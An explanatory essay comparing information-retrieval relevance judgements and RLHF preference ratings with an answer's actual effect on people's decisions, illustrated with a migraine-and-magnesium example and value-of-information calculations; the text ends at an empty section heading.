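# Relevance judgements and preference ratings compared with an answer's effect on what people decide

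## What is a relevance judgement, and what does it stand in for?

A relevance judgement is a person's assessment of how well a document or answer meets a query or need. Researchers in information retrieval, the field behind search engines, have collected these judgements since the 1950s to compare how well search systems work. Developers of AI assistants collect similar judgements called preference ratings, in which a person chooses between two answers to the same request or scores a single answer. Raters can give either kind of judgement as soon as they finish reading, but people who ask these systems questions usually have a problem to deal with and will act on what they find.

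*Relevance*, a literature review by Saracevic (2006), treats relevance as a relation between a piece of information, such as a document, and a context, which may be a topic, need, problem or task. The two are related through some property, such as topicality or utility, and to some degree. So calling something "relevant" is incomplete unless the context, property and degree are also specified. A leaflet can be highly relevant to the topic of migraine but useless for a particular patient's problem. Saracevic adds that most definitions in the field also include whoever does the judging, who may be the user, a judge or an information specialist.

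### From task to consequence

A woman who has frequent migraines has heard that magnesium tablets prevent them. Her task is to decide whether to take the tablets. She does not know whether they work for people like her, or whether they interfere with the pills she already takes, and this gap in her knowledge is her information need. Her query is the words she types, perhaps only "magnesium migraine", which express only part of that need. The answer she gets may be ten links from a search engine or a few paragraphs from an assistant. Somebody may then judge the answer. She makes her decision, and the consequence over the following months could be fewer attacks, no change, an upset stomach, or time lost that she could have spent on a drug that works. The full sequence is task, information need, query, answer, judgement, decision and consequence.

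A relevance judgement is the only step after the answer that a stranger can supply. A company can pay anyone who reads English to say whether a page is about magnesium and migraine, but only the person who asked can decide what to do and experience the effect on her headaches.

Medical informatics has a similar chain. Coiera (2019), in *Assessing Technology Success and Failure Using Information Value Chain Theory*, divides the use of a computer system into five steps: the interaction, the information received, the changed decision, the changed care and the patient's outcome. For example, a doctor opens a record full of laboratory results and learns something new from one of them. She therefore stops one drug and prescribes another, and the patient gets better, gets worse or stays the same. Doctors read records far more often than they change a decision because of one, and they change decisions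 more often than patients measurably benefit. Coiera's list of measures for search systems places precision and document relevance at the information step, counts of correct and incorrect decisions at the decision step, and illness and death at the outcome step.

Coiera warns against assuming that a good result at one step carries over to the next, and equally against requiring it to. A video-consultation service meant to save patients a journey can succeed without making anybody healthier. Many queries are similar. Someone who looks up the year of a film out of curiosity has little to decide afterwards, so a relevant answer may be all they want. The migraine case is different because a decision depends on the answer.

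### Testing a search engine

Researchers use a test collection to compare search systems. Sanderson (2010), in *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems*, lists the collection's parts: a fixed set of documents, a set of topics (written statements of what someone wants to know), and a record of which documents are relevant to which topic. A system searches the documents for every topic, and a program checks the results against the record.

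The pattern goes back to the librarian Cyril Cleverdon, who ran a series of experiments at Cranfield in England around 1960. For the best known, Cranfield II, he took 1,400 documents, each consisting of a title, authors' names and an abstract, from the reference lists of about 200 recent research papers. He asked each paper's author to write down the question the paper addressed and to rate each reference from 1 to 5 for relevance to it. Students then compared every document with every question and sent the authors any others that might be relevant. This produced 221 questions with complete judgements. The judges had needed the information themselves, and they knew how they had used the documents they cited.

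The Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST has organised since 1992, works on a far larger scale, and its judgements are further removed from a real need for information. The imagined user in its classic search task was an analyst searching on behalf of someone else. TREC's assessors wrote fifty topics a year, and the organisers tried to have each assessor judge the results for the topics she had written. One topic, reproduced by Sanderson, is how foreign textile imports have affected the US textile industry, and it specifies what counts as part of that industry, including dyeing and knitting. NIST's *Data* (2000) defines a document as relevant if assessors would use information from it in an imagined report on the topic. They answer yes or no, and one usable passage in a long document is enough for a yes. The definition therefore includes a use for the document,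 but that use is imaginary and the same for every topic, and nobody has to act on the report.

Assessors cannot read a whole collection for every topic, so they read a pool. Each participating research group submits a ranked list of documents for each topic. The organisers merge the top of these lists, most often the first 100 documents from each, and sort the merged set by document number so that the assessors cannot tell which ones a system ranked highly. Clough and Sanderson explain in *Evaluating the performance of information retrieval systems using test collections* that documents outside the pool often count as not relevant, although nobody has looked at them.

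The simplest score is precision, the fraction of the retrieved documents that are relevant. Suppose a search for "magnesium migraine" returns ten pages and an assessor marks seven of them as relevant: two summaries of clinical trials, a hospital leaflet, a news story, a sufferer's blog and two shop pages with a paragraph on headaches. The other three pages are about magnesium alloys. Precision at ten is 0.7. A rival system that finds five relevant pages scores 0.5 on this topic, and researchers average over fifty topics or more before they call one system better. Each shop page adds 0.1 to the score, the same as a trial summary.

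Precision at ten doesn't depend on the order of the ten results. Average precision accounts for order by taking the mean of the precision values at the rank of each relevant document. If those seven pages are the only relevant ones in the collection, a list with them in places 1 to 7 scores 1.0, while a list with them in places 4 to 10 scores about 0.53. Other measures use graded judgements, such as 2 for relevant, 1 for partially relevant and 0 for the rest. All of these measures are calculated from the judgements assessors recorded while reading.

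Commercial search companies do something similar. *Understanding relevance of health research* describes how they contract people to rate how helpful search results are for specific queries, and how they aggregate the search behaviour of millions of users, most of whom are probably unaware of it.

### Training an assistant on choices

Raters' judgements of an AI assistant's answers are also used to train the assistant. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers, and a language model (GPT-3) learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts. The contractors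 then ranked several machine-written answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts which answer a rater would prefer. Finally, the assistant answered about 31,000 further prompts, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted it towards higher scores from the reward model, without any further human ratings.

The link between choices and scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. It starts from the assumption that every item has a hidden positive strength and that people's choices are a noisy reflection of it: the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. If r is the logarithm of the strength, this becomes

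P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(r_A - r_B)))

Suppose an assistant writes two answers to the migraine sufferer's question, and the reward model scores answer A at 1.4 and answer B at 0.4. The difference is 1, and 1 / (1 + exp(-1)) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that about 73 raters in 100 would choose A. Equal scores give 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding 10 to both scores doesn't change the prediction, because it depends only on the difference.

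The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. Training uses the formula to infer scores from the raters' recorded choices. Each choice carries a penalty, which *HPS* (2025) writes as the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the answer the rater picked. In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if she picked B, and training adjusts the scores to reduce the total penalty over all comparisons. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents this as the standard way to build a reward model. The formula is also starting to be used beyond assistants, and *RENEW* (2026) applies it to a model that predicts how an environment will change.

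The fitted scores measure how often people choose an answer. If 70 raters in 100 pick A over B, the scores will differ by about 0.85, whichever answer is right about magnesium. The formula allows for raters who disagree at random, but a mistake that most raters share raises the wrong answer's score.

Preference ratings are also used to rank the finished assistants. Ouyang and colleagues had raters compare outputs on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training, and the raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model to the GPT-3 model of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred an InstructGPT model with less than a hundredth of GPT-3's parameters. InstructGPT also gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3 on a test of truthfulness, and when it had to work from a supplied text it made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.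 In that experiment, training on preferences went together with better answers by other standards, but those standards also assess the text and not what a reader would have done with it. Ouyang and colleagues claim only that the procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences of a specific group of people", mostly their raters and themselves.

### Why the measuring stops at the verdict

For the migraine question, a relevance assessor reads a page and a written topic and marks whether the page is relevant, while a preference rater reads two answers and picks the better one. Neither has to act on what they read by taking the tablets. Most raters of InstructGPT's answers also had to guess why a customer had written the prompt. If the migraine sufferer judged the answers herself, nobody would have to guess what she needed, but on the day she read an answer she still could not know how the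 next three months would go.

There are good practical reasons for stopping there. To compare two ranking algorithms by their consequences, researchers would have to recruit a large number of people with migraine, show half of them one list and half the other, and count attacks for months, while sleep, stress and other medicines also affected the count. Since most reading changes no decision, most participants would add only noise. With a test collection, a researcher can load the documents, run the topics and compute the scores without recruiting anyone. Cleverdon wanted a laboratory like this, where he could study indexing methods without the variables of a working library. *The Philosophy of Information Retrieval Evaluation* makes the same case for modern test collections, which give experiments more statistical power at a lower cost than user studies. Clough and Sanderson add that user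 studies are difficult to replicate, whereas any laboratory can reuse a shared collection. Many laboratories do so. When Sanderson looked through 40 papers from a leading 2004 search conference, he found TREC collections in 28 of them.

Judging is still slow, and Clough and Sanderson call it a bottleneck in building new collections. Much of RLHF's appeal is that it gets around this, because a trained reward model can score any number of new answers without a rater. Using a reward model also puts the training signal one step further from the person who asked.

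Assessors often disagree about individual documents, but a different panel would rank the systems in much the same order. In an experiment reported in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, Voorhees repeatedly ranked competing systems using different combinations of three independent sets of judgements for 48 TREC topics, and the order hardly changed. Ouyang and colleagues found something comparable in a preliminary check, in which raters who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. This agreement doesn't establish that the ranking is the one that matters to the asker, because every panel answered the same sort of question at the same stage. Voorhees herself lists the objection that topical similarity is not utility, and replies that many techniques developed in the laboratory have gone on to improve search systems in operation.

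Her reply treats the judgement as a surrogate measure, which is easy to obtain and stands in for the outcome of interest. Doctors use blood pressure this way when the outcome they care about is strokes. Even a perfectly repeatable surrogate can mislead if the things that improve it leave the outcome unchanged or make it worse. Here the outcome of interest is the decision outcome, which is what the person decides or does after reading, scored by whether it is correct or serves her goals. Search researchers have recognised this problem for some time. *Evaluation Methodologies in Information Retrieval*, a seminar report edited by Agosti, Fuhr and colleagues, lists "from relevance to utility" among the five main themes in the issues that participants named as crucial to their field before the seminar. For both search engines and assistants, the question is how far an answer that the reader judges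 favourably also leads her to a better decision, and under what conditions it doesn't.

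## How much of the information need does a query carry?

An assessor or rater usually knows nothing about the person asking except her query. If the query leaves out something that would change which answer is best, even a careful assessor will miss it. Librarians met this problem long before search engines existed, because visitors to a reference desk often ask for something other than what they need.

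### From a vague unease to two words

In the 1960s Robert Taylor, who ran a centre for information science at Lehigh University, interviewed librarians in specialist libraries about how they find out what a visitor wants. *Question-Negotiation and Information Seeking in Libraries* (Taylor, 1968) draws on those interviews to describe how a question takes shape. It distinguishes four levels of need, and the migraine sufferer passes through all of them.

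The visceral need may be no more than a dissatisfaction she can't express. She has spent another Saturday with a headache and feels that something ought to change. The conscious need is an ambiguous, rambling description in her head: the attacks seem to come more often, a colleague recommends magnesium, she already takes tablets for her blood pressure and hates side effects, and perhaps poor sleep is the real trouble. The formalized need is a question she could ask a doctor. Would magnesium reduce the attacks of someone who has four a month, and is it safe with her blood-pressure tablets? The compromised need is the question reworded to suit what the system can deliver, so she types "magnesium migraine".

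She leaves something out at each step. When she turns her rambling thought into a question, she omits her bad sleep, and with it the possibility that magnesium is the wrong thing to ask about. She also omits her dislike of side effects, which affects how large a benefit would make magnesium worth taking. Her two-word query then leaves out the four attacks a month, the blood-pressure tablets and the fact that she has a decision to make. A student writing an essay about magnesium could type the same query. A page on how magnesium acts on nerve cells would suit the student, but an assessor who sees only the query could fairly mark it relevant for both of them.

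A good reference librarian works back from the compromised question to the formalized one, and sometimes to the conscious one. The librarians Taylor interviewed tried to find out the subject, the visitor's purpose and background, how the question fitted the library's files, and what sort of answer the visitor would accept. Taylor thought purpose was probably the most critical of these, because people who cannot define what they want can often explain why they want it. One visitor asked for an address from a directory, and the conversation led to a search on moulds. Another wanted to check that a place existed and turned out to need material on rat repellents. An assessor cannot question the person who typed the query in this way.

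### What the asker cannot specify

The information scientist Nicholas Belkin argued that part of an information need isn't there for a listener to recover, although Taylor's account might suggest that a patient enough listener could recover all of it. He hypothesised that a person starts a search because she recognises an anomaly in what she knows about some situation, such as a gap, a doubt, or two things that don't fit together. He called this an anomalous state of knowledge. She can often describe the situation, but she generally can't specify what information would resolve the anomaly, because that would require the knowledge she lacks. *Investigating the Anomalous States of Knowledge Hypothesis in a Real-Life Problem Situation* (2005) places this idea at Taylor's first two levels, before the need has become a proper question.

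Magnesium supplements can be dangerous for people whose kidneys work poorly. If the migraine sufferer has never heard this, she won't mention her kidneys, however long her query is. A longer query helps only with the things she already knows are important.

The hypothesis is awkward for any system that looks for the documents most similar to the query, because such a system treats the query as a description of the document the person needs. *ASK for Information Retrieval* (Belkin, Oddy and Brooks, 1982) is a design study for a different kind of system, which would represent the structure of a person's anomalous state of knowledge, represent documents in a compatible form, and try a variety of retrieval strategies for resolving the anomaly. Saracevic describes the same mismatch from the reader's side. A search system matches queries to documents, whereas people relate what they read to their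 problem and to what they already know, and they can find a use for a document that has little in common with their query.

The asker is therefore a better judge than a stranger, but only to a limited extent. She left her kidneys out of the query because she did not know they mattered, and for the same reason she cannot mark down an answer that fails to mention them. A pharmacist who knew her medical history would judge that answer better than she could.

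### Needs that change during the search

Taylor objected to treating an inquiry, and the relevance of its answers, as single events. He had about twenty undergraduates record their searches on questions of their own, and most of the questions in the four searches he discusses had no answer in any single book or paper. One student had to assemble an answer from seven places in one book, and another had to change the question after failing to find enough information. Three later lines of research developed Taylor's objection, and each has a consequence for judgements made at one moment.

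Brenda Dervin, a communication researcher, described people as moving through a situation until a gap stops them. They look for something to bridge the gap, and the value of what they find depends on whether it helps them move on. In interviews based on this approach, which she called sense-making, Dervin asked people to retell an episode step by step, with the questions that arose at each step and how the answers helped or hindered. On this view, a rating of a leaflet means little unless one knows where the reader was stuck. A page on magnesium doses is useless to a migraine sufferer who is still wondering whether to see a doctor, but valuable to her a week later in the pharmacy.

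Carol Kuhlthau studied how students research their assignments and divided the process into six stages: initiation, selection of a topic, exploration, formulation of a focus, collection and presentation. Confidence often falls during exploration, when students meet sources that contradict one another or what they already believed, and recovers once they find a focus. A student may therefore give a low rating to a source that unsettles her during exploration, even if she later bases her essay's argument on it. Almost anything on the topic seems relevant to her until she has a focus, after which she wants only sources that bear on her particular question.

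Marcia Bates compared searching to picking berries that are scattered over the bushes. In her account, a searcher picks up a reference here and a fact there, and each find can change the query and even the need behind it. The topics in a test collection are fixed, so a page gets no credit for leading the reader to search for something else, as when the migraine sufferer reads it and looks up sleep and headaches instead.

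A judgement can also be right for one step and wrong for the whole task. *A Model for Evaluation of Interactive Information Retrieval*, by Belkin, Cole and Liu, gives the example of someone choosing hybrid cars to inspect at local dealers. He reads about one model and adds it to his list, so the search seems successful at that point. He then reads about a second model that is better in every respect, and removes the first. The paper proposes evaluating a search system at three levels: how useful the whole episode was for the task, how much each interaction contributed to the task, and how well each interaction met its own immediate goal. Most relevance judgements cover only part of the third level.

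### Judging someone else's query

If the query omits much of the need, the person who wrote it should judge results differently from a stranger. Chouldechova and Mease (2013) tested this at Google in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*. They invited paid assessors in the United States to submit queries from their own search histories that they had typed for personal reasons, and collected 23,530 over 19 weeks. In six experiments, they showed assessors a query with two lists of ten results side by side and asked which list they would prefer if they had issued the query. Each query went to its owner and to five other assessors, and the screen did not mark which queries were the assessor's own.

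In five of the experiments, the researchers made one list worse on purpose. For example, they put Google's 42nd to 50th results where the better list had the 12th to 20th, or they dropped the third word from a long query before running it. Choosing the better list scored +1, having no preference scored 0, and choosing the worse list scored -1. Owners had the higher average in all five experiments, and the difference was statistically significant in three. The gaps ranged from 0.003 to 0.049, while the averages ranged from 0.03 to 0.37.

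Even small gaps like these affect how many judgements a company has to buy. In the experiment with the missing word, Chouldechova and Mease calculated that it would take 24 owners or 43 strangers to show which list was better. When they swapped two of the top five results with two from lower down, it would take 191 owners or 322 strangers. But when they inserted two weaker results near the top, 60 of either would be enough, so strangers can evidently see some differences in quality as well as owners can.

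The sixth experiment compared two real versions of Google's ranking algorithm, and nobody knew in advance which was better. Strangers had tended to dislike the change, but live traffic measurements were much closer to neutral. The owners' judgements were also close to neutral. Chouldechova and Mease admit that this result cannot convince outsiders, because they disclose neither the algorithms nor the traffic data.

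There are two reasons to be cautious about the other five. First, "better" meant closer to Google's ranking, which is right only on average. Second, in three of the experiments the better list was also Google's top ten, which owners might have remembered, although the first experiment avoided this problem and still found a significant difference. The result is compatible with the stable rankings Voorhees found. Her assessors worked from written topics, which contain far more information than a query, and an order averaged over dozens of topics can stay the same despite many individual misjudgements.

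Yiqun Liu's *Understanding Web Search Satisfaction in a Heterogeneous Environment* gives the example of a traveller flying to the United States who wants to know the restrictions on both checked and carry-on baggage. The traveller searches for "baggage restrictions" and later "carry-on baggage liquids", and clicks on pages that include American Airlines' policy on checked bags, Air Canada's baggage information and an article on the best way to pack a suitcase. An assessor who sees only one query and one page can confirm that the page is about baggage, but doesn't know that the traveller needs both sets of rules or which of them an earlier page has already supplied.

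In the study behind the example, students carried out assigned search tasks and rated how useful each clicked page had been. Nine assessors then rated the pages' relevance, seeing only the query and the document. Their ratings correlated with the students' at 0.33, where 1 is a perfect linear relation and 0 is none. Few pages that the assessors rated irrelevant had helped the students, but many that they rated relevant had not helped either. Liu concludes that relevance is necessary for usefulness but not sufficient. Another fifteen assessors, who saw the task description and the whole sequence of queries and clicks, rated usefulness instead, and their ratings correlated with the students' at 0.41. A statistical model that combined both sets of ratings with records of behaviour, such as the time spent on a page, reached 0.52. Context helped, but much of the variation in the students' ratings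 remained unexplained. Because the students' tasks were assigned, the gap between assessors' and searchers' ratings may be larger when the need is real.

Raters of AI assistants are in much the same position when they score answers to prompts they did not write. A prompt of several sentences usually tells them more than a three-word query, but an assistant's answer makes more choices on the asker's behalf than a list of links does, and each choice depends on something about the asker. Suppose one answer recommends a magnesium dose and the other advises the asker to talk to a pharmacist about her blood-pressure tablets first. If her prompt did not mention the tablets, a rater may well see the second answer as needlessly cautious. Raters can check an answer against what the prompt states, but for the rest they have to imagine a typical asker or go by the answer's own qualities, such as its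 clarity or apparent thoroughness. A reward model trained on their choices has the same limits.

### When the assistant asks first

An assistant can ask questions, as Taylor's librarians did. It could choose them by value of information, asking only where the reply might change its recommendation. Such questions should bring the answer closer to the user's need, but they may also affect how carefully people check the answer. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment on this with 180 people recruited online.

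Each participant made three everyday decisions from a pool of six, such as finding a flat in Chicago or planning a night in New York. Every decision had three parts, and each part combined a hard constraint with a preference that the instructions left open. In the smart-lock scenario, the lock had to be in place within a week, but participants could prefer to fit it themselves or have someone else do it. The assistant asked half of the participants about their preferences in two of the three parts before answering, and answered the other half straight away.

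The researchers prepared the answers in advance, so they controlled the errors exactly. Each participant received one answer that met every constraint and two that each broke one. In the group that got questions, one error fell in a part the assistant had asked about and the other in the part it had not. Where the assistant had asked, the flawed paragraph still followed the preference the participant had just expressed. For example, someone who wanted to fit the lock herself might get a plan for doing so that used a mounting bracket that took two weeks to arrive. The constraints stayed on the screen beside the answer, and the researchers told participants to check the answer against them. Across the sample, each of the 18 possible errors appeared equally often in parts with and without a question, so a difference between the two cannot come from some errors being easier to spot.

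Participants who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing an answer, compared with 81 seconds in the other group. They accepted 60% of all answers unchanged, compared with 46% in the other group. Acceptance rose from 61% to 76% for correct answers and from 39% to 52% for flawed ones. The questions therefore made people more likely to accept both correct and flawed answers, but hardly changed how well they told the two apart, since the difference in acceptance was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them.

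The table gives results only for flawed answers. The last two columns split the group that got questions by where the error was.

| Flawed answers | No questions | Questions | Error in a part asked about | Error in the part not asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole answer unchanged | 39% | 52% | 60% | 43% |
| Left the flawed paragraph unchanged | 57% | 66% | 72% | 59% |
| Named the error in a request for changes | 38% | 30% | 23% | 37% |
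| Said later that they had noticed the error | 50% | 40% | 37% | 43% |

Participants accepted errors in the part the assistant had not asked about roughly as often as the group that got no questions. Most of the additional errors they accepted were in the parts it had asked about, and they also named those errors less often.

Many participants did not notice the errors. At the end of the study, the researchers explained each planted error and asked participants whether they had spotted it at the time. The group without questions said yes for half of the flawed answers and the group with questions for 40%, a difference that could be due to chance. When cases where participants had only suspected a problem are included, the figures rise to 73% and 63%, which is also not a significant difference. The sample may have been too small to detect a difference, and people may overstate what they noticed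 once someone has pointed it out. Participants left the flawed paragraph unchanged in 90% of the cases where they had only suspected a problem, almost as often as when they had noticed nothing (92%). When they had noticed the specific error, they left the paragraph unchanged in 24% of cases.

Participants who had answered questions also felt better understood, rating the assistant's understanding of their requirements 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.9 in the other group. They rated their satisfaction 5.3, compared with 4.9, and reported less need to double-check, although their general trust in the assistant was no higher. Their higher satisfaction was partly justified, because the answers fitted their preferences better and they asked for fewer changes based on taste. But a satisfaction score would have favoured the assistant that asked questions even though two in three answers broke a constraint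 in both groups.

Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations that their data cannot separate. People may regard a part of the decision as settled once they have discussed it, or they may read a paragraph less critically when they see their own preference reflected in it. An important limit of the experiment is that nobody was going to live in the flat or wait for the bracket. A person who really had a neighbour coming to feed the cat might have checked the dates. The study also does not show that clarifying questions do harm overall, because it fixed the number of errors in advance, while in ordinary use a good question may prevent some of them.

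### Queries that carry almost all of the need

Many queries, unlike the migraine question, ask for a specific item. Someone who types the name of a bank wants its website, and someone who asks when a pharmacy closes wants a time. Taylor calls this kind of request a command: the person has already assumed that the item she asks for will satisfy her. A stranger can judge the result about as well as she can, so a relevance judgement comes close to measuring whether the need was met.

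The query alone is enough to judge an answer when the correct answer is the same for everyone who might ask and the asker is right about which item she needs. Both conditions usually hold when someone is finding a known website or document, looking up a settled fact, or converting a currency. They can also hold for requests to an assistant that include the material to work on, such as a pasted paragraph whose spelling needs correcting. They fail for most questions about treatments, purchases, travel plans or contracts, where the best answer depends on the asker's circumstances and what she is willing to give up.

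Taylor's evidence doesn't show how often a simple request conceals a larger need. He chose specialist libraries because their visitors brought substantive questions, and he noted that no quantitative data on these conversations existed. His examples of the directory address and the place name do show that a query's wording is a poor guide to whether it conceals a larger need. "Maximum daily dose of paracetamol" looks like a request for a settled fact, and every packet gives a figure for adults. The safe figure may be lower for someone who weighs 45 kilograms or has liver disease, but neither the query nor an assessor's judgement that the answer is relevant would reveal that such a person was asking.

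## When is a relevant answer worth anything to a decision?

As the paracetamol example shows, a relevant answer can still harm the person who asked. Since the early 1970s, information scientists have tried to distinguish what a document is about from what it is worth to its reader.

### Relevance and utility

*A definition of relevance for information retrieval* (Cooper, 1971) defines relevance by logical implication, starting with systems that store facts as separate sentences and answer yes-or-no questions. A stored sentence is relevant if it belongs to a set that implies an answer and would no longer do so if any sentence were removed. Suppose the question is whether the migraine sufferer can safely take magnesium, and the system holds three sentences: people with kidney failure cannot safely take magnesium supplements, she has kidney failure, and magnesium is a metal. The first two together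 imply that the answer is no, and neither implies it alone, so both are relevant. The third is also about magnesium, but it is not relevant because the answer follows without it. The definition is exact only for facts stored in a formal language, but it also serves as a guide to what "relevant" means for documents in ordinary English.

Logical relevance is stricter than being on topic, but it doesn't take the reader into account. If the migraine sufferer already knows about her kidneys and would never take the tablets, the two relevant sentences are no use to her. Cooper therefore distinguished relevance from utility, which is how useful the information ultimately is to the user. *Beyond Relevance* (2026) traces this history and explains that utility depends on the user's situation, intent and task.

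The philosopher Patrick Wilson built on Cooper's logic in a 1973 paper on what he called situational relevance. Information is situationally relevant if it helps answer a question that matters to a particular person, given what she already knows. The migraine sufferer takes blood-pressure tablets, so information about whether magnesium interferes with them is situationally relevant to her.

Wilson also doubted that subject indexes could do much to help people make decisions. In *Patrick Wilson*, White describes Wilson's example of someone deciding whether to sell his car and use public transport. Even a complete and well-indexed library may not help him. Its subject headings may not match his decision, and the items on the right topic may be of poor quality. Items that he needs to read together, such as a bus timetable and a price guide for used cars, may be on such different topics that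 no single search finds both. Wilson would have liked indexes to show what each piece of writing could help people do, but he saw little hope of that.

Saracevic (1996), in *Relevance reconsidered*, argued that any search involves several kinds of relevance. A search engine computes system relevance when it matches the query "magnesium migraine" to a page. Topical relevance depends on whether the page is about magnesium and migraine, and cognitive relevance on whether the reader can understand it and learn something from it. A review of clinical trials written for neurologists could be on topic but too technical for the reader to understand. Situational relevance, which Saracevic equates with utility, depends on whether the page helps with the reader's decision, and affective relevance on whether it suits the reader's goals and motives.

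### Measuring what a search is worth

Cooper (1973), in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness*, argued that the user's own valuation of a system's output would be a near-ideal measure of the system, if somebody could quantify it properly. In part II of the paper, he expressed this valuation as what users would have been willing to give up, for example in dollars, to use the system. If a woman would have paid five dollars for a hospital leaflet and nothing for a shop's page, the leaflet was worth five dollars more to her than the page.

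Cooper conceded that nobody could run evaluations this way. He proposed treating practical measures as approximations of the ideal one, and preferring those whose simplifying assumptions are most plausible. Precision, for instance, rests on the assumption that all relevant pages are worth the same. Commercial search engines approximate utility by recording which results people click and how long they stay on a page.

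Soergel (1976), in *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?*, disagreed with Cooper about the ideal itself. He thought that a search should count as useful if it improves the user's performance at her task, whether or not she is satisfied with it. His argument rests on recall, the share of all relevant documents that a search finds. Cooper had held that recall by itself is not a meaningful measure of a system. Soergel replied that high recall is unimportant or even harmful in many searches but vital in others. A cook who wants one soup recipe gains nothing from another thousand. But a doctor checking whether a drug has ever caused birth defects needs the one report that says so. If the search misses that report, he will be just as satisfied as if it didn't exist. Wilson similarly thought that an information system should aim to meet people's needs, and that their satisfaction doesn't show that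 it has.

Cole and colleagues (2009), in *Usefulness as the criterion for evaluation of interactive information retrieval*, proposed testing search systems by how useful they are for the searcher's task. If someone were searching for a hybrid car to buy, they would judge the search by whether he picked suitable models, how many steps he took and how long he spent. Usefulness is broader than relevance because it applies to a process as well as to a document. If the system suggests comparing two cars side by side, the buyer can say whether that helped, although it would be odd to call the suggestion relevant.

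The proposal requires a task whose success somebody can measure. Cole and colleagues acknowledge that specific measures are hard to find. In the car example, the researchers would need to know which models suited this buyer before they could say whether he had chosen well.

### Why researchers keep topical relevance

An assessor can judge whether a page is about migraine without knowing who asked, but the page's usefulness depends on who is asking and when. *Meaningful, Useful and Legitimate Information in the Use of Index Numbers* (2025) gives the example of a cookbook that is useful to someone who wants a delicious meal and useless to someone who wants a healthy diet. To build a reusable test collection around usefulness, researchers would have to specify for each query what the asker wants, what she knows and which pages she has read.

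Topical judgements avoid these problems, and Voorhees found that different panels' judgements put systems in much the same order. Voorhees adds that laboratory tests are more diagnostic than user studies. If a researcher changes the ranking algorithm but keeps the documents, queries and judgements fixed, any change in the score must come from the algorithm.

Sometimes topical relevance is the same as usefulness. Cole and colleagues accept it as the right criterion for any step where the person's immediate goal is to gather documents on a topic. For example, a medical librarian collecting every trial of magnesium for a review needs documents about magnesium trials, and will assess their quality later.

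Some researchers proposed basing retrieval on how much information reduces a person's uncertainty, but the idea never caught on. Saracevic suggests that this may be because people everywhere understand relevance in similar ways, which isn't true of uncertainty. He also notes that information can increase uncertainty. A trial that found no benefit from magnesium might leave the migraine sufferer less sure than she was after her colleague's recommendation, and still save her from a bad choice. Measuring that benefit requires looking at what she chooses.

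### The value of information

Decision theorists worked out such a measure in the 1960s. The value of information is the expected outcome when a person chooses after receiving an answer, minus the expected outcome of the best choice she could make without it. Let U(a, θ) be the payoff from action a when the true state of the world is θ, and let s be the answer she receives. Then

VoI = E_s[ max_a E(U(a, θ) | s) ] − max_a E(U(a, θ))

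Here E is a probability-weighted average, and max_a means choosing the best available action. The first term covers every answer she might receive, because the calculation gives the source's value before she knows what it will tell her.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that magnesium works for 40% of people like the migraine sufferer. Taking it is worth +10 to her if it works and −10 if it doesn't, counting side effects and wasted months. Not taking it is worth 0. Without more information, the expected value of taking it is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 10 = −2, so she shouldn't take it. She should take it only if the chance that it works for her rises above 0.5.

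With a perfect answer, she would know whether they work for her. She would take them in the 40% of cases where they do, gaining 10, and leave them otherwise. Her expected outcome would be 4, so the answer is worth 4.

Now suppose the source's answer is right 80% of the time, whether the truth is yes or no. Out of 100 people in her position, magnesium would help 40. Of those 40, 32 get a correct yes, and 12 of the other 60 get a wrong one. All 44 take the tablets. The 32 gain 320 in total, and the 12 lose 120 despite following a good source. The net gain is 200, so the answer is worth 2 for each of the 100 people.

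An accurate page about how magnesium acts on nerve cells leaves her estimate at 0.4. She still doesn't take the tablets, so the page is worth 0 to this decision.

Finally, a shop's page gives everybody the answer yes, so it carries no information about her. If she trusts it as 80% reliable, she will raise her estimate from 0.4 to 32/44, or about 0.73, and take the tablets. Her real chance of benefiting is still 0.4, so her expected outcome falls from 0 to −2.

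| Answer | What she does | Expected outcome | Gain over having no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | Takes the tablets if it says yes | 4 | 4 |
| Right 80% of the time | Takes the tablets if it says yes | 2 | 2 |
| Accurate background | Leaves the tablets | 0 | 0 |
| Always yes, trusted as 80% reliable | Takes the tablets | −2 | −2 |

All four answers are about magnesium and migraine, so an assessor could mark them all as relevant, and a rater who didn't know how reliable each source was could score them alike. The migraine sufferer couldn't tell the shop's page from a yes given by the 80% source either. After reading either one, she would put her chance of benefiting at 0.73 and expect to gain about 4.5 points by taking the tablets. Cooper's price would also fail to distinguish the two sources. If the points were dollars, she would have paid up to two dollars in advance for either,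 because she believed both were 80% reliable.

A source can also be right more often than not and still be worth nothing. With these payoffs, a source that is right with probability q has no value when q is between 0.5 and 0.6, because even a yes doesn't raise her estimate above 0.5. When q is above 0.6, the source is worth 10q − 6.

The same answer can have a very different value for someone else. Suppose a man has the same 40% chance but hardly minds a failed treatment, so he loses only 2 from it instead of 10. Without any advice, his expected outcome from taking magnesium is 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 2 = 2.8, so he would take it anyway. The 80% source raises this to 2.96, because some people like him would skip tablets that would not have worked. The answer is worth 0.16 to him, compared with 2 to her. A stranger judging the answer could not tell that its value differs so much without knowing how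 each of them feels about a failed treatment.

### Assumptions and omissions

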